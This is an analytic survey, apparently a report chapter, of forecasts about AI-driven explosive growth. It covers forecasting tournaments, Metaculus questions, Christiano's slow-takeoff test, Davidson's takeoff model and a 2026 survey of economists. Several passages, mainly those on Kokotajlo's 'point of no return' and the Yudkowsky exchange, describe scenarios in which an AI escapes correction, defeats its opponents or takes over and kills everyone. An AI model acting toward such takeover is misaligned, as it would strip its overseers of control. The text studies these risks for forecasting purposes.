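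Participants first answered alone and then joined teams, which discussed the questions and wrote up the best arguments for their median forecast and for higher and lower ones. The institute gave prizes for good explanations. It couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for long-run questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what another group of forecasters will answer. This gives forecasters a reason to work hard now, provided that they expect the other group to work hard too, but it doesn't penalize mistakes that both groups make.

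Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. Over the tournament, the spread of superforecasters' answers about when advanced AI would arrive shrank by 38%, while the spread of AI experts' answers grew by 35%.

The growth question was whether world real GDP in any year up to 2100 would be more than 15% above its highest level in any earlier year. Growth of 15% a year doubles output in five years, which is a much lower bar than explosive growth. The institute repeated the question in a survey after the tournament, without rewards or teamwork. The table gives median answers, with the number of respondents in brackets.

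| Group | Tournament | Later survey |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34) | 3% (78) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10) | 10% (58) |
| AI experts | 25% (5) | 5% (23) |

The tournament column covers only people who also took the survey. The median among all experts who answered in the tournament was 19%. The AI experts' drop from 25% to 5% may not mean that anyone changed their mind, because the 25% is the median of five answers and the 5% comes from a larger group.

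### What a low answer meant

Superforecasters could give fast growth a 3% chance because they doubted that transformative AI would arrive this century, doubted that it would raise growth so much, or expected a catastrophe first. Their answers to the tournament's other questions make the third reason implausible for most of them. Williams reports that the median superforecaster gave a 5% chance of human extinction before 2250. Superforecasters also gave about a 6% chance that world production of primary crops would fall by at least 70% within three years at some point before 2100. Such disasters could account for only a few percentage points of the 97% chance of no fast growth. The experts were more worried and gave a 5% chance of extinction before 2080.

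Choosing between the other two explanations is harder because the answer depends on what counts as AGI. In the survey, AGI meant cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly as that would. Superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070. They gave a 3.8% chance to "transformative AI", defined as growth above 15%, by the same year. If growth that fast requires AGI, their forecasts imply an 87% chance of no AGI by 2070, a 9% chance of AGI without such growth, and a 4% chance of both, so most of their doubt was about AGI.

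But the tournament had also asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 21% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2100. They gave only a 2.75% chance of growth above 15% by 2100, which suggests that they thought AGI was likely but would almost never raise growth that much. Both readings can be right if they expected an AI that Bostrom would recognise as general but that cost too much, or had too many gaps in its abilities, to replace workers across the economy. In that case, their low growth forecast is partly a forecast of AI without fast growth, though anyone using the survey's stricter definition would see it as a forecast of no AGI.

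The same comparison shows that the groups disagreed more about what AGI would do to the economy than about whether it would arrive. AI experts gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2070 in the survey and a 15% chance of transformative AI. Dividing the second median by the first is crude, but it implies that they thought fast growth about 75% likely if AGI came, compared with 29% for the superforecasters.

That conclusion depends on answers that contradict one another. The chance of 15% growth by 2100 should be at least as high as the chance by 2070, because the later date includes the earlier period. Yet the AI experts' median probability was 15% for 2070, in a question that called the event transformative AI, and 5% for 2100, in a question only about GDP. The superforecasters' median also fell, from 3.8% for 2070 to 3% for 2100. If the 5% is closer to what the AI experts believed, their implied chance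 of fast growth after AGI was at most about a quarter, and the disagreement with superforecasters disappears.

Other changes of wording had similar effects. Hadshar found that about 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but about 38% agreed that AGI "will arise within the next 50 years", which is nearly the same period. Hadshar also estimated the superforecasters' timelines indirectly, by entering their forecasts of such things as computing costs into Ajeya Cotra's model, which estimates when the computing power to train transformative AI will be affordable. The result was about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, roughly nine times their direct answer. The two forecasts may be consistent, since the rest of the model's assumptions were Cotra's and many participants might have rejected them.

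### How the tournament's AI forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four concerned AI performance, and on all four, progress was faster than most participants had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual result.

| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts |
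|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' probabilities were two to four times as high as the superforecasters', but still mostly low. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the tournament's dates for AGI reflect what informed people thought in 2022 and are a poor guide now.

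It is less clear what the errors imply about growth. The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Participants also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. So they underestimated software and overestimated technologies that require factories and equipment. An economy growing 15% a year would need a great deal of both. Anyone who raises the tournament's growth forecast because AI improved faster than expected should also consider that physical investment went more slowly.

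Although the superforecasters were less accurate on AI, the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate, but it still did not clearly beat that rule. Accuracy on short-run questions did not correlate with any particular view of long-run risk, so the results so far don't show whose forecast for 2100 to trust.

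Forecasters have since done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared a survey's median forecasts with results on five AI benchmarks. The forecasts were about right on two, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. Some respondents apparently erred on Cybench by judging how hard the test looked instead of extending the trend, but forecasters of economic growth after AGI have no trend to extend.

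### How much weight small crowds can bear

A larger crowd reduces sampling error. If the tournament's five AI experts had been a random sample of their profession, there would be a 94% chance that the profession's median answer lay between their lowest and highest answers, and a smaller chance for any narrower range. With a random sample of 174 people, the number who answered Barnett's question, there would be a 95% chance that the true median lay between about the 43rd and 57th percentiles of their answers.

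None of these crowds was a random sample. People who have read a great deal about explosive growth have much more reason to forecast what will happen five years after AGI arrives than people who think talk of AGI is nonsense. Adding more of these readers makes the median steadier but not more accurate. Metaculus itself says that averaging cancels individual errors only if the whole group isn't biased in the same way.

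The gap between the two projects is far too large to be sampling error. If the chance of human-level AI by 2100 is 75%, as the superforecasters estimated on the Bostrom question, a 58% chance of 30% growth afterwards implies an overall chance of about 43%. The superforecasters gave only a 2.75% chance to growth of 15%. Some of the difference may come from definitions of AI and from what people learned after 2022, but much of it probably depends on who chose to take part. Neither project has a track record on questions that look this far ahead to show which group's forecasts to trust.

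AI forecasters could soon enlarge these crowds at little cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best systems are now about as accurate as superforecasters on that benchmark. These systems would bring more computation to the growth questions, but like human forecasters, they have no data from economies with AGI.

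The medians are therefore most useful as rough evidence that some well-informed people take a possibility seriously. Barnett's 58% is a good reason not to dismiss explosive growth after human-level AI, and a government could fairly cite it when planning for that possibility. But it should not change its plans if the figure moves to 50% or 65%. The forecasts of output per person come from fewer than 20 people, so they hardly provide even this rough evidence.

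## Will world output double in four years before it doubles in one?

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output has to grow 18.9% a year to double in four years, about six times the current rate, so even a "slow" takeoff would bring the fastest world growth on record. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, and he also expected output to double in eight years (9.1% a year) before it doubled in two (41% a year).

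The four-year period must end before the one-year period begins. Otherwise nearly every takeoff would count as slow, because output normally at least doubles over any four years that include a one-year doubling.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) contrasts this test with Nick Bostrom's definition, which starts only at human-level AI. Under Christiano's test, much of the economic change could happen before AI reaches that level. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that people will take Christiano's word "slow" to mean that advanced AI arrives later, and suggests "smooth" and "sharp" in place of "slow" and "fast". In a slow takeoff, AI starts to transform the economy earlier, while it is still weaker than AGI.

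### Why Christiano expected a slow takeoff

Christiano's basic argument is that people can usually build a worse version of a technology before they can build the best one, and that a slightly worse AGI would have almost as large an effect as AGI itself. So someone should have AI that can make the economy grow 50% a year before anyone has AI that can make it grow 100% a year. He thought the gap between the two would probably be years, not months or decades.

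He also argued that if a company can raise enough money from investors to train an AI that could take over the world, a rival could have raised half as much six months earlier. The rival could have trained a weaker AI that could still transform the world, and earned enormous profits until the stronger one appeared.

Christiano regarded nuclear weapons as the main historical exception, and the difference between chimpanzees and humans as the best argument against his view. Chimpanzee brains are much like human brains, yet chimpanzees have built no industry. If an AI slightly below AGI were like a chimpanzee, it would be nearly useless, and output would hardly change until AGI arrived. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science or run factories, whereas AI developers select for usefulness at every stage.

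Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, rejected the second premise of this argument in a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He argued that a small change in a system can cause a huge change in its effects. In a nuclear pile, the chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 others on average, but keeps growing if it produces 1.001. He also knew of no cryptocurrency that, a year before Bitcoin, had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

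Christiano agreed that such jumps happen in individual projects, but thought them unlikely at the leading edge of a heavily funded field, where companies have already made the easy improvements. He expected investment in AI to reach trillions of dollars, and Deutsche Bank's estimate of $4 trillion in data-centre spending by 2030 fits that expectation. Heavy investment makes it harder for one project to leap far ahead of the others, but it doesn't show that AI weaker than AGI can double the world economy.

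### Whether the Metaculus forecasts fit together

Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) opened about a month after Christiano published his test. In April 2025, its 221 forecasters gave a median probability of 57% that the four-year doubling would come first, with a range of 40% to 65%. The median was also 57% in December 2024 and October 2025.

In September 2025, 45 forecasters put a 61% chance on Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022). A yes to that question doesn't imply that output will double in four years before it doubles in one, or the reverse. If growth jumped from 3% to 45% and stayed there, output would double in four years before it doubled in one, but no eight-year doubling would come before the first two-year doubling. If growth instead stayed at 10% for eight years and then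 jumped to 100%, an eight-year doubling would come before the first two-year doubling, but no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling.

*Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (WilliamKiely, 2020) asks whether world output will double in any four-year period before 2050. The median forecast rose from 34.4% on Metaculus in December 2024, with 91 forecasters, to 43% in October 2025, with 92. Because the number of forecasters barely changed, the rise came mainly from existing forecasters changing their answers or from old forecasts expiring.

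The 57% and the 43% seem at first to contradict each other. Metaculus plans to resolve Christiano's question on 1 January 2050. If a yes requires a four-year doubling by then, a yes can't be more likely than a four-year doubling of any kind.

The figures are consistent if forecasters answer Christiano's question on the assumption that one of the two doublings happens. They may assume this because they expect Metaculus to leave the question unscored if neither does. A one-year doubling normally counts as a four-year doubling too, so the 43% covers both slow and fast takeoffs. Multiplying it by the 57% from Christiano's question gives about a 24.5% chance of a slow takeoff by 2050, leaving 18.5% for a fast one and 57% for neither. Forecasters may instead expect Metaculus to keep the question open after 2050, in which case some of the 57% they give on Christiano's question covers later doublings.

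The 43% also fits the Metaculus forecast for the first year of 30% world growth. A straight line between the forecast's lower quartile, December 2035, and its median, January 2055, gives a 43% chance of such a year by January 2050.

### Historical precedents for a fast takeoff

AI Impacts searched for times when world output doubled without having already doubled over a period at most four times as long. Using long-run estimates mostly from the economist J. Bradford DeLong, it calculated how long output had taken to double by each date, then looked for an earlier doubling that took no more than four times as long.

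AI Impacts found two apparent cases in which output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, but had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, and had probably not doubled in any earlier period of 24,000 years. Records for that time are sparse, so AI Impacts extrapolated from the growth that preceded it, which was at a rate that would have doubled output in about 45,000 years.

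The three centuries after 1300 came close. Output doubled in that time and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300, but it had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the growth after 1300 was a recovery.

The Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff by this standard. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* uses a different set of historical estimates, in which the doubling of output that ended in 1500 took 539 years, and those that ended in 1820, 1870 and 1913 took 223, 83 and 33 years. Each doubling took between 37% and about 50% as long as the one before. A fast takeoff would require a doubling to take less than 25% as long as the one before, and none since 1913 has come close to that.

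Both fast cases therefore depend on estimates of prehistoric output, which are far more speculative than the pre-1820 figures that Maddison considered partly conjecture. The best-documented acceleration was slow, but it is only one case. It took more than a century, which gave people time to copy each other's machines and build railways. An AI takeoff might leave much less time for such copying and building.

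### When gradual progress in AI produces a fast takeoff

AI could improve steadily for many years and still fail Christiano's test. Suppose machines produce 0.1% of world output and their output triples every year. After three years their output has grown 27-fold, but they have added less than 3% to the world economy. Most of the increase in total output comes in the last few years before machines dominate. GDP would therefore barely change at first and then grow explosively, even though AI had progressed steadily throughout.

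Christiano replied with a calculation in which machines can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus machine output. In the table, human output stays at 100 and machine output triples every year.

| Year | Machine output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
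| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

The first one-year doubling comes in year 5, as machine output rises from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the four years before that, total output grows by a factor of 1.98, just short of a doubling. If human output also grows 3% a year, the factor is 2.19, and the takeoff counts as slow.

Tripling each year is therefore close to the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. If machine output is multiplied by r each year and human output is fixed at 1, the first one-year doubling begins when machine output reaches 1/(r − 2). When r is 2.5, machine output at that point is twice human output, and total output has grown 2.9-fold over the previous four years, so the takeoff is clearly slow. When r is 4, machine output is half of human output, and total output has grown 50% over the previous four years, so the takeoff is fast. If human output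 instead grows 3% a year, the boundary is at an r of about 3.2. If r is 2 or less and human output is fixed, total output never doubles in a single year.

Estimates of r depend heavily on how people measure machine output. By Korinek and McKelvey's figures, US spending on AI computing grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, which would suggest a slow takeoff, but their quality-adjusted measure grew more than 20-fold a year, which would suggest a fast one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour. If human cognitive labour grows even 1% a year, AI's grows at least sixfold. None of these figures measures r, because spending doesn't reflect improvements in quality, and doubling cognitive labour need not double the output of anything people buy.

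Christiano thought that AGI's economic output was already more than tripling each year, but he expected several things to slow the takeoff. The most important was that people and machines are complements, so each makes the other more productive. An AI that drafts contracts might let a lawyer serve twice as many clients, even if the AI could not serve any of them alone. AI therefore raises growth earlier, while a shortage of human work limits growth later, and both effects make a slow takeoff more likely.

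He gave perhaps a 30% chance that one form of complementarity would make the takeoff clearly slow. AI may learn to do short tasks well before long ones, which would leave people to plan projects and connect the pieces. A critic replied that firms gain so much from removing people entirely that complementarity hardly matters. The slowest remaining step limits the speed of a whole process, so an AI that instantly does 90% of a job makes the job at most ten times faster.

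When Christiano proposed the test, he gave a fast takeoff a 30% chance. He later raised this to 40–50%, which leaves a 50–60% chance of a slow one, close to the Metaculus median. Nearly all of his probability for a fast takeoff was on cases close to the boundary with a slow one, and he gave less than 10% to an abrupt jump to vastly more powerful AI. He thought a slow takeoff very likely if AGI revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars a year before AI became transformative. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend on how one valued speculative investment in AI.

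The answer also depends on when AI transforms the economy. World output was still growing at about 3% a year in 2026. A four-year doubling that began in January 2027 would end in December 2030, and a one-year doubling that began before then would almost certainly make the takeoff fast. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has argued that a slow takeoff is therefore hard to reconcile with AGI arriving within a few years. By his account, Christiano agrees that AGI within ten years would probably mean a fast takeoff. Christiano sees the lack of acceleration as a reason to expect AGI later, while Kokotajlo mostly sees it as a reason to expect a fast takeoff.

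### Losing control before growth accelerates

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that forecasters should not use growth to measure takeoff. He cared most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This could come years before anyone is harmed, for instance when a company deploys an AI system that it can no longer correct.

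Kokotajlo reasoned that better AI would cause both the point of no return and faster growth, but that the two might require different abilities and that the delay between ability and effect might differ. Anyone who expects the two to coincide would have to show that the abilities arrive together and that the delays are similar.

He offered European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World output still followed roughly its old trend, and growth rose sharply only around 1850. People in the conquered regions had lost control of their future long before any statistics on world output would have shown the change.

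The precedent is open to dispute. Maddison's figures show slightly faster growth after 1700 than before, and an empire's conquests are at best a loose analogy for an AI's. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, one participant concluded that the Industrial Revolution gave less support to part of the argument than they had thought. Kokotajlo warned against relying much on such analogies, since other cases might support the opposite conclusion. Such analogies show that control can change hands before growth accelerates, but not how likely this is with AI.

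His two imagined futures are more useful for judging Christiano's test. In one, companies make large profits from weak AI for years, and everyone can see the danger growing. But new machines take so long to spread through the economy that growth stays near 3% until a far more powerful AI takes over. Growth then jumps to 300% without passing through 30%. This takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition, although people had years of warning.

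In the other scenario, a government combines the largest computing centres and suddenly produces an AGI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AGI is clever enough to defeat its opponents but too expensive to replace many workers. World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, because costs fall slowly and the AGI needs time to obtain more computers. The takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, although people lose control before growth accelerates.

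According to Kokotajlo, Christiano wasn't persuaded and still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. He argued that companies would develop and introduce AI products far more quickly than earlier technologies, so AI could raise growth in the months or years before much better versions appeared. This argument is most convincing for software, which a firm can install in a day, and weaker for industries that must wait for permits, power lines or machine tools. The growth economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt note that major technologies such as the steam engine and the computer can even lower output at first, while firms pay to reorganise their work.

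Kokotajlo would judge a takeoff by conditions before the point of no return, such as whether people see clear warnings, whether they understand the risk, and whether one group or several have advanced AI. These conditions are closer to what matters than world output is, but no statistical agency reports them, and people would disagree about how to score them.

### Growth that never accelerates because the world ends

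Christiano described a fast takeoff as growth rising from 3% to 3,000% a year without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky replied that he expected no such rise, writing that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead". He would call this a fast takeoff only if an AI converting the solar system to its own purposes over a few days counted as a doubling of world output.

He expected growth to stay ordinary until then, largely because of regulation. He argued that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the remaining time went to getting permission to sell it. Cities that stop people from building houses would also stop AI from building them. A company whose AI was about to end the world might have the technology for a true self-driving car, but regulators would still be a few years away from approving it.

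Christiano thought this plausible for some countries but improbable for the whole world. A government that allowed new factories, solar panels, robots and mines could grow rapidly even if others refused. He accepted that takeoff could be abrupt if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then changed their minds.

Christiano's main reply was that he expected AI to speed up AI research gradually, with earlier systems giving smaller boosts before AI doubled the whole field's rate of progress. If a final system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one should have been able to do so in a month, and the explosion would have started then. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the field's rate of progress well enough for this argument to work. He expected the decisive system to be an unusual prototype, perhaps from a poorly funded part of the field.

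The statement "there was no four-year doubling first" would be true in very different futures. Growth might jump from 3% to 100%, everyone might die while growth is 5%, or AI might never accelerate growth. A year before the jump or the deaths, official statistics could look the same in all three. Slow growth today is weak evidence either for or against Yudkowsky's view, because he and someone who expects AI to disappoint would both predict it.

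Rob Bensinger, who took part in the wider discussion, estimated that Yudkowsky would give a slow takeoff far less than a 30% chance because so many conditions would have to be met. Developers would have to build AI that could double the economy but could not lead to superintelligence within four years. Businesses would have to find profitable uses for it quickly, and regulators would have to allow them. Christiano could answer that these conditions are not independent, since an AI valuable enough to double the economy would give businesses strong reasons to adopt it and governments strong reasons to allow it.

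Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for an earlier event they disagreed about. Christiano thought that a year of 10% world growth before any catastrophe was very likely. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to achieve without major political change, and wanted to exclude growth from pandemic recovery. He agreed that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look like the beginning of the future Christiano predicted. The difficulty was that ordinary statistics could prove Christiano right, but nothing could prove Yudkowsky right before the world ended.

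### Measures based on what AI can do

In his full report, Davidson measured impact takeoff by the time it takes world growth to rise from 5% to 20% a year, excluding recoveries from wars and disasters. Growth last exceeded 5% in 2006. He thought impact takeoff was probably more important than capability takeoff but harder to forecast, because it depends on regulation, safety concerns and physical equipment.

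In Davidson's model, even unlimited cognitive labour would raise GDP only about fourfold if technology and the stock of machines and buildings stayed fixed. Fourfold is still two doublings, so a sudden supply of AI workers could double output within a year before the shortage of equipment stopped further growth. The model leaves out many of the delays that would prevent firms from using those workers so quickly.

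In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson mainly measured takeoff by the time between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. He first estimated how much more "effective compute" it would take to train the stronger AI, and his best guess was 10,000 times as much. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the software, so it doubles if new software needs half as much computation for the same result.

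If people kept increasing their spending and improving chips and software, effective compute would roughly triple each year, and the gap would take eight years to cross. More realistic limits on investment lengthened this to about 12 years. Allowing AI to automate part of the research shortened it to about five, because each improvement helped produce the next. The median fell to about three years once Davidson allowed for uncertainty about how hard AGI is to train and how easily AI can automate research.

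For tasks in software and hardware research alone, the median was longer, at 4.3 years. Those tasks may be easier for AI than tasks in the rest of the economy, so by the time AI can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it may already do most of the work in AI research. The research takeoff therefore starts earlier. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gave about a 15% chance that the general takeoff would last less than a year even if progress were entirely continuous.

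More recent models often leave out GDP. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts the time between AI that can fully automate coding and superintelligence. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same group's estimate that a leading laboratory working at full speed would take 18 months to get from automated coding to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field.

An 18-month takeoff would leave little time for output to complete a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling begins. Suppose growth stays at 3% a year until AI automates coding, and the first one-year doubling begins 18 months later, when AI surpasses the top experts. Output would have to grow about 51% a year during those 18 months to complete a four-year doubling first. But if building factories and power stations delays the one-year doubling by several years, output has time to double more slowly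 first. A very fast takeoff in AI capabilities could then count as slow under Christiano's test.

These models also depend on assumptions that researchers have little data to check. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Model's date for automated coding could move from 2028 to 2049 depending on one assumption, whether the length of the tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, replaced the model's 33 parameters with eight, which makes the assumptions easier to inspect but doesn't provide the data needed to check them.

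Ord (2026) also points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that each round of AI improvement takes some minimum time, since researchers or AI systems must train and test the new model. Christiano had imagined AI doubling the speed of research in six months, then again in three, and so on. If the intervals kept halving, infinitely many doublings would fit into a year. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress may still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite within a fixed time. Ord models AI research and doesn't address how long the rest of the economy would take to respond.

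Ajeya Cotra proposed measuring takeoff speed with something between AI's abilities and GDP. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would first improve itself for months with little visible effect on physical technology, then produce centuries of progress within months or even days. Those who expect a slow takeoff think AI would also have to automate factories and chip production, so the change would take years and people would see it coming. Many sceptics expect research to speed up only modestly. Cotra suspects that much of the disagreement about AI risk comes from these different expectations, even among people who expect AGI in the same year.

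## Expert surveys that ask about growth under stated AI progress

As the 2022 tournament showed, it can be hard to tell whether a low growth forecast comes from doubt about AI's future abilities or from doubt about their effect on the economy. A 2025 Kent Clark Center poll of prominent economists did not separate these doubts. It asked whether AI adoption would cause "a substantial increase" in the growth of income per person in the US and Western Europe over ten years. Daron Acemoglu of MIT commented that applications able to raise productivity "aren't around yet", and that complex organisations would take time to adopt them. Eric Maskin of Harvard saw general agreement that AI would help, but considerable uncertainty about when. Panellists who agreed could have had almost any level of AI in mind, and could have expected growth to rise by half a percentage point or by ten percentage points.

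In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described three levels of AI ability and asked for a growth forecast under each, which separated doubt about AI progress from doubt about its effect on growth. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 at AI companies and 25 at policy institutes), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public.

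### Three scenarios for 2030

The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030. AI counts as able to do a task only if some system can do it as cheaply and reliably as a human professional.

- **Slow progress:** AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can handle almost all programming jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
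- **Rapid progress:** No freelance programmer can outperform AI. AI researchers finish years of work in months or days, and robots do household and factory work faster than people.

The rapid scenario comes close to AGI but also includes physical work.

Respondents estimated the chance that a panel of experts, meeting at the end of 2030, would pick each scenario as the best match for actual AI progress. Economists on average gave 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. The other groups answered similarly, with AI experts giving rapid progress 16.1%, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. The question included an earlier expert panel's average of 22.3% for the rapid scenario, which may have made the answers more alike.

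The questions covered US real GDP growth over two periods, from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030 and from the start of 2045 to the start of 2050. Respondents gave a median and the 10% and 90% quantiles for their unconditional forecast and for the rapid scenario, but only a median for the other two scenarios.

### Who answered

The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid experts $100 an hour, but only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts (3%) completed it. The researchers then removed 26 who did not meet the criteria for their group. The response rate was 70% among superforecasters and 29% among the public.

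Nobel laureates and other well-known economists were one of the target groups, but only two of them are in the final sample. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to experienced and North American respondents, so one economist's answer can count 13 times as much as another's. The weighting lowered the economists' median forecast for 2045–2049 under rapid progress from 4.0% to 3.5%. It can't correct for differences of opinion between economists who would spend a working day on such a survey and those who wouldn't.

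The researchers also emailed experts whose answers looked inconsistent or unusual and invited them to revise. Unusual answers included median growth above 30% or below −2%, and any forecast in which AI progress moved growth in the opposite direction from more than 85% of respondents. People who expected explosive growth, or thought rapid progress would damage the economy, were therefore more likely to get an email. Nobody had to change an answer, and the researchers excluded one only if the unconditional forecast lay outside the range of the three conditional ones, which is impossible if one of the scenarios must happen. The medians changed little, and the largest change for economists was from 3.5% to 3.3%, for 2025–2029 under rapid progress.

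### Growth of 3.5% under rapid progress

The table gives each group's median forecast of annual US growth. The last column gives the medians of the 10% and 90% quantiles.

| Group | 2025–2029, unconditional | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, unconditional | 2045–2049, rapid | Range for 2045–2049, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
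| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

Economists' median growth forecasts for 2045–2049 were 2.0% under slow AI progress, 2.8% under moderate progress and 3.5% under rapid progress. Weighting these by the scenarios' probabilities gives 2.6%, close to their unconditional forecast. An economist with these views who became certain of rapid progress would therefore expect only about one percentage point more growth, so doubt about AI's abilities explains little of why the unconditional forecast is low.

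The US economy grew 4.06% a year between 1951 and 1973, so even the growth economists expect in the rapid scenario has a precedent. Metaculus forecasters expected growth of 7.41% after AGI, but their forecast was for the world economy and used a different threshold for AI progress. The economists' 2.5% forecast still implies that AI has some effect, since two official long-run projections put US growth in the late 2040s at only 1.3% and 1.6%, largely because the population is ageing.

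Economists expected larger changes outside GDP. Under rapid progress, they thought the share of adults who work or are looking for work would fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed roughly half of the fall, or ten million jobs, to AI. They expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth, up from 71% in 2023. The public's growth forecasts were close to the economists', but 57% of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists.

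Neither period is ideal for measuring the effect of rapid progress. The first ends at the beginning of 2030, but the scenario describes abilities at the end of that year. The first period also includes 2025, which was nearly or completely over when people answered. If the economy grew 2.4% in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow 3.9% a year for the remaining three years to average 3.3% over all five.

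The second period begins 15 years later, and respondents gave no growth forecasts for the years in between. A respondent could expect five years of 10% growth in the 2030s, followed by a return to 3.5%. That boom would make the economy about 36% larger in 2050 than steady 3.5% growth would, but it would not change the respondent's answer for either period. Karger and colleagues project that GDP in 2050 would be 25% larger under rapid progress than in the unconditional forecast, assuming that growth changes smoothly between the two periods.

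Karger and colleagues found that differences between groups were small compared with disagreement within them. Many people instead see the dispute as one between two professions, as in the title of an August 2026 article in the magazine *Asterisk*, "Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?" The AI experts clearly disagreed among themselves, as the middle half of their growth forecasts for 2045–2049 under rapid progress ran from 3.1% to 10.0%. Economists agreed with each other much more, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from 3.0% to 4.5%. The typical AI expert expected more growth than three-quarters of economists did.

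### What the medians leave out

The ranges in the table run from the median of respondents' 10% quantiles to the median of their 90% quantiles. Using medians reduces the influence of careless answers, but it also hides minority views. If nine of ten economists are sure that growth will be between 1% and 5%, and the other is sure that it will be between 20% and 40%, the median 90% quantile is below 5%, and readers can't tell from the range that anyone expected faster growth.

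Karger and colleagues therefore also built pooled distributions by fitting a bell curve to each person's three numbers and averaging the curves. In the example, the pooled distribution gives a 10% chance of growth above 20%. For the rapid scenario, they gave more weight to people who thought the scenario more likely.

Under rapid AI progress, the 90th percentile of the economists' pooled distribution for growth in 2045–2049 is 8.4%, compared with 7.0% by the first method.

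| Group | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, rapid | 2045–2049, unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 1.5% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| AI experts | 3.5% | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| Superforecasters | 3.4% | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| Public | 2.0% | 7.4% | 0.8% |

A bell curve fitted to the typical economist's numbers for 2045–2049 (1.0%, 3.5% and 7.0%) gives growth above 10% a probability of less than 0.5%. Most of the 5.0% must therefore come from a few economists who expect much faster growth or are far more uncertain than their colleagues.

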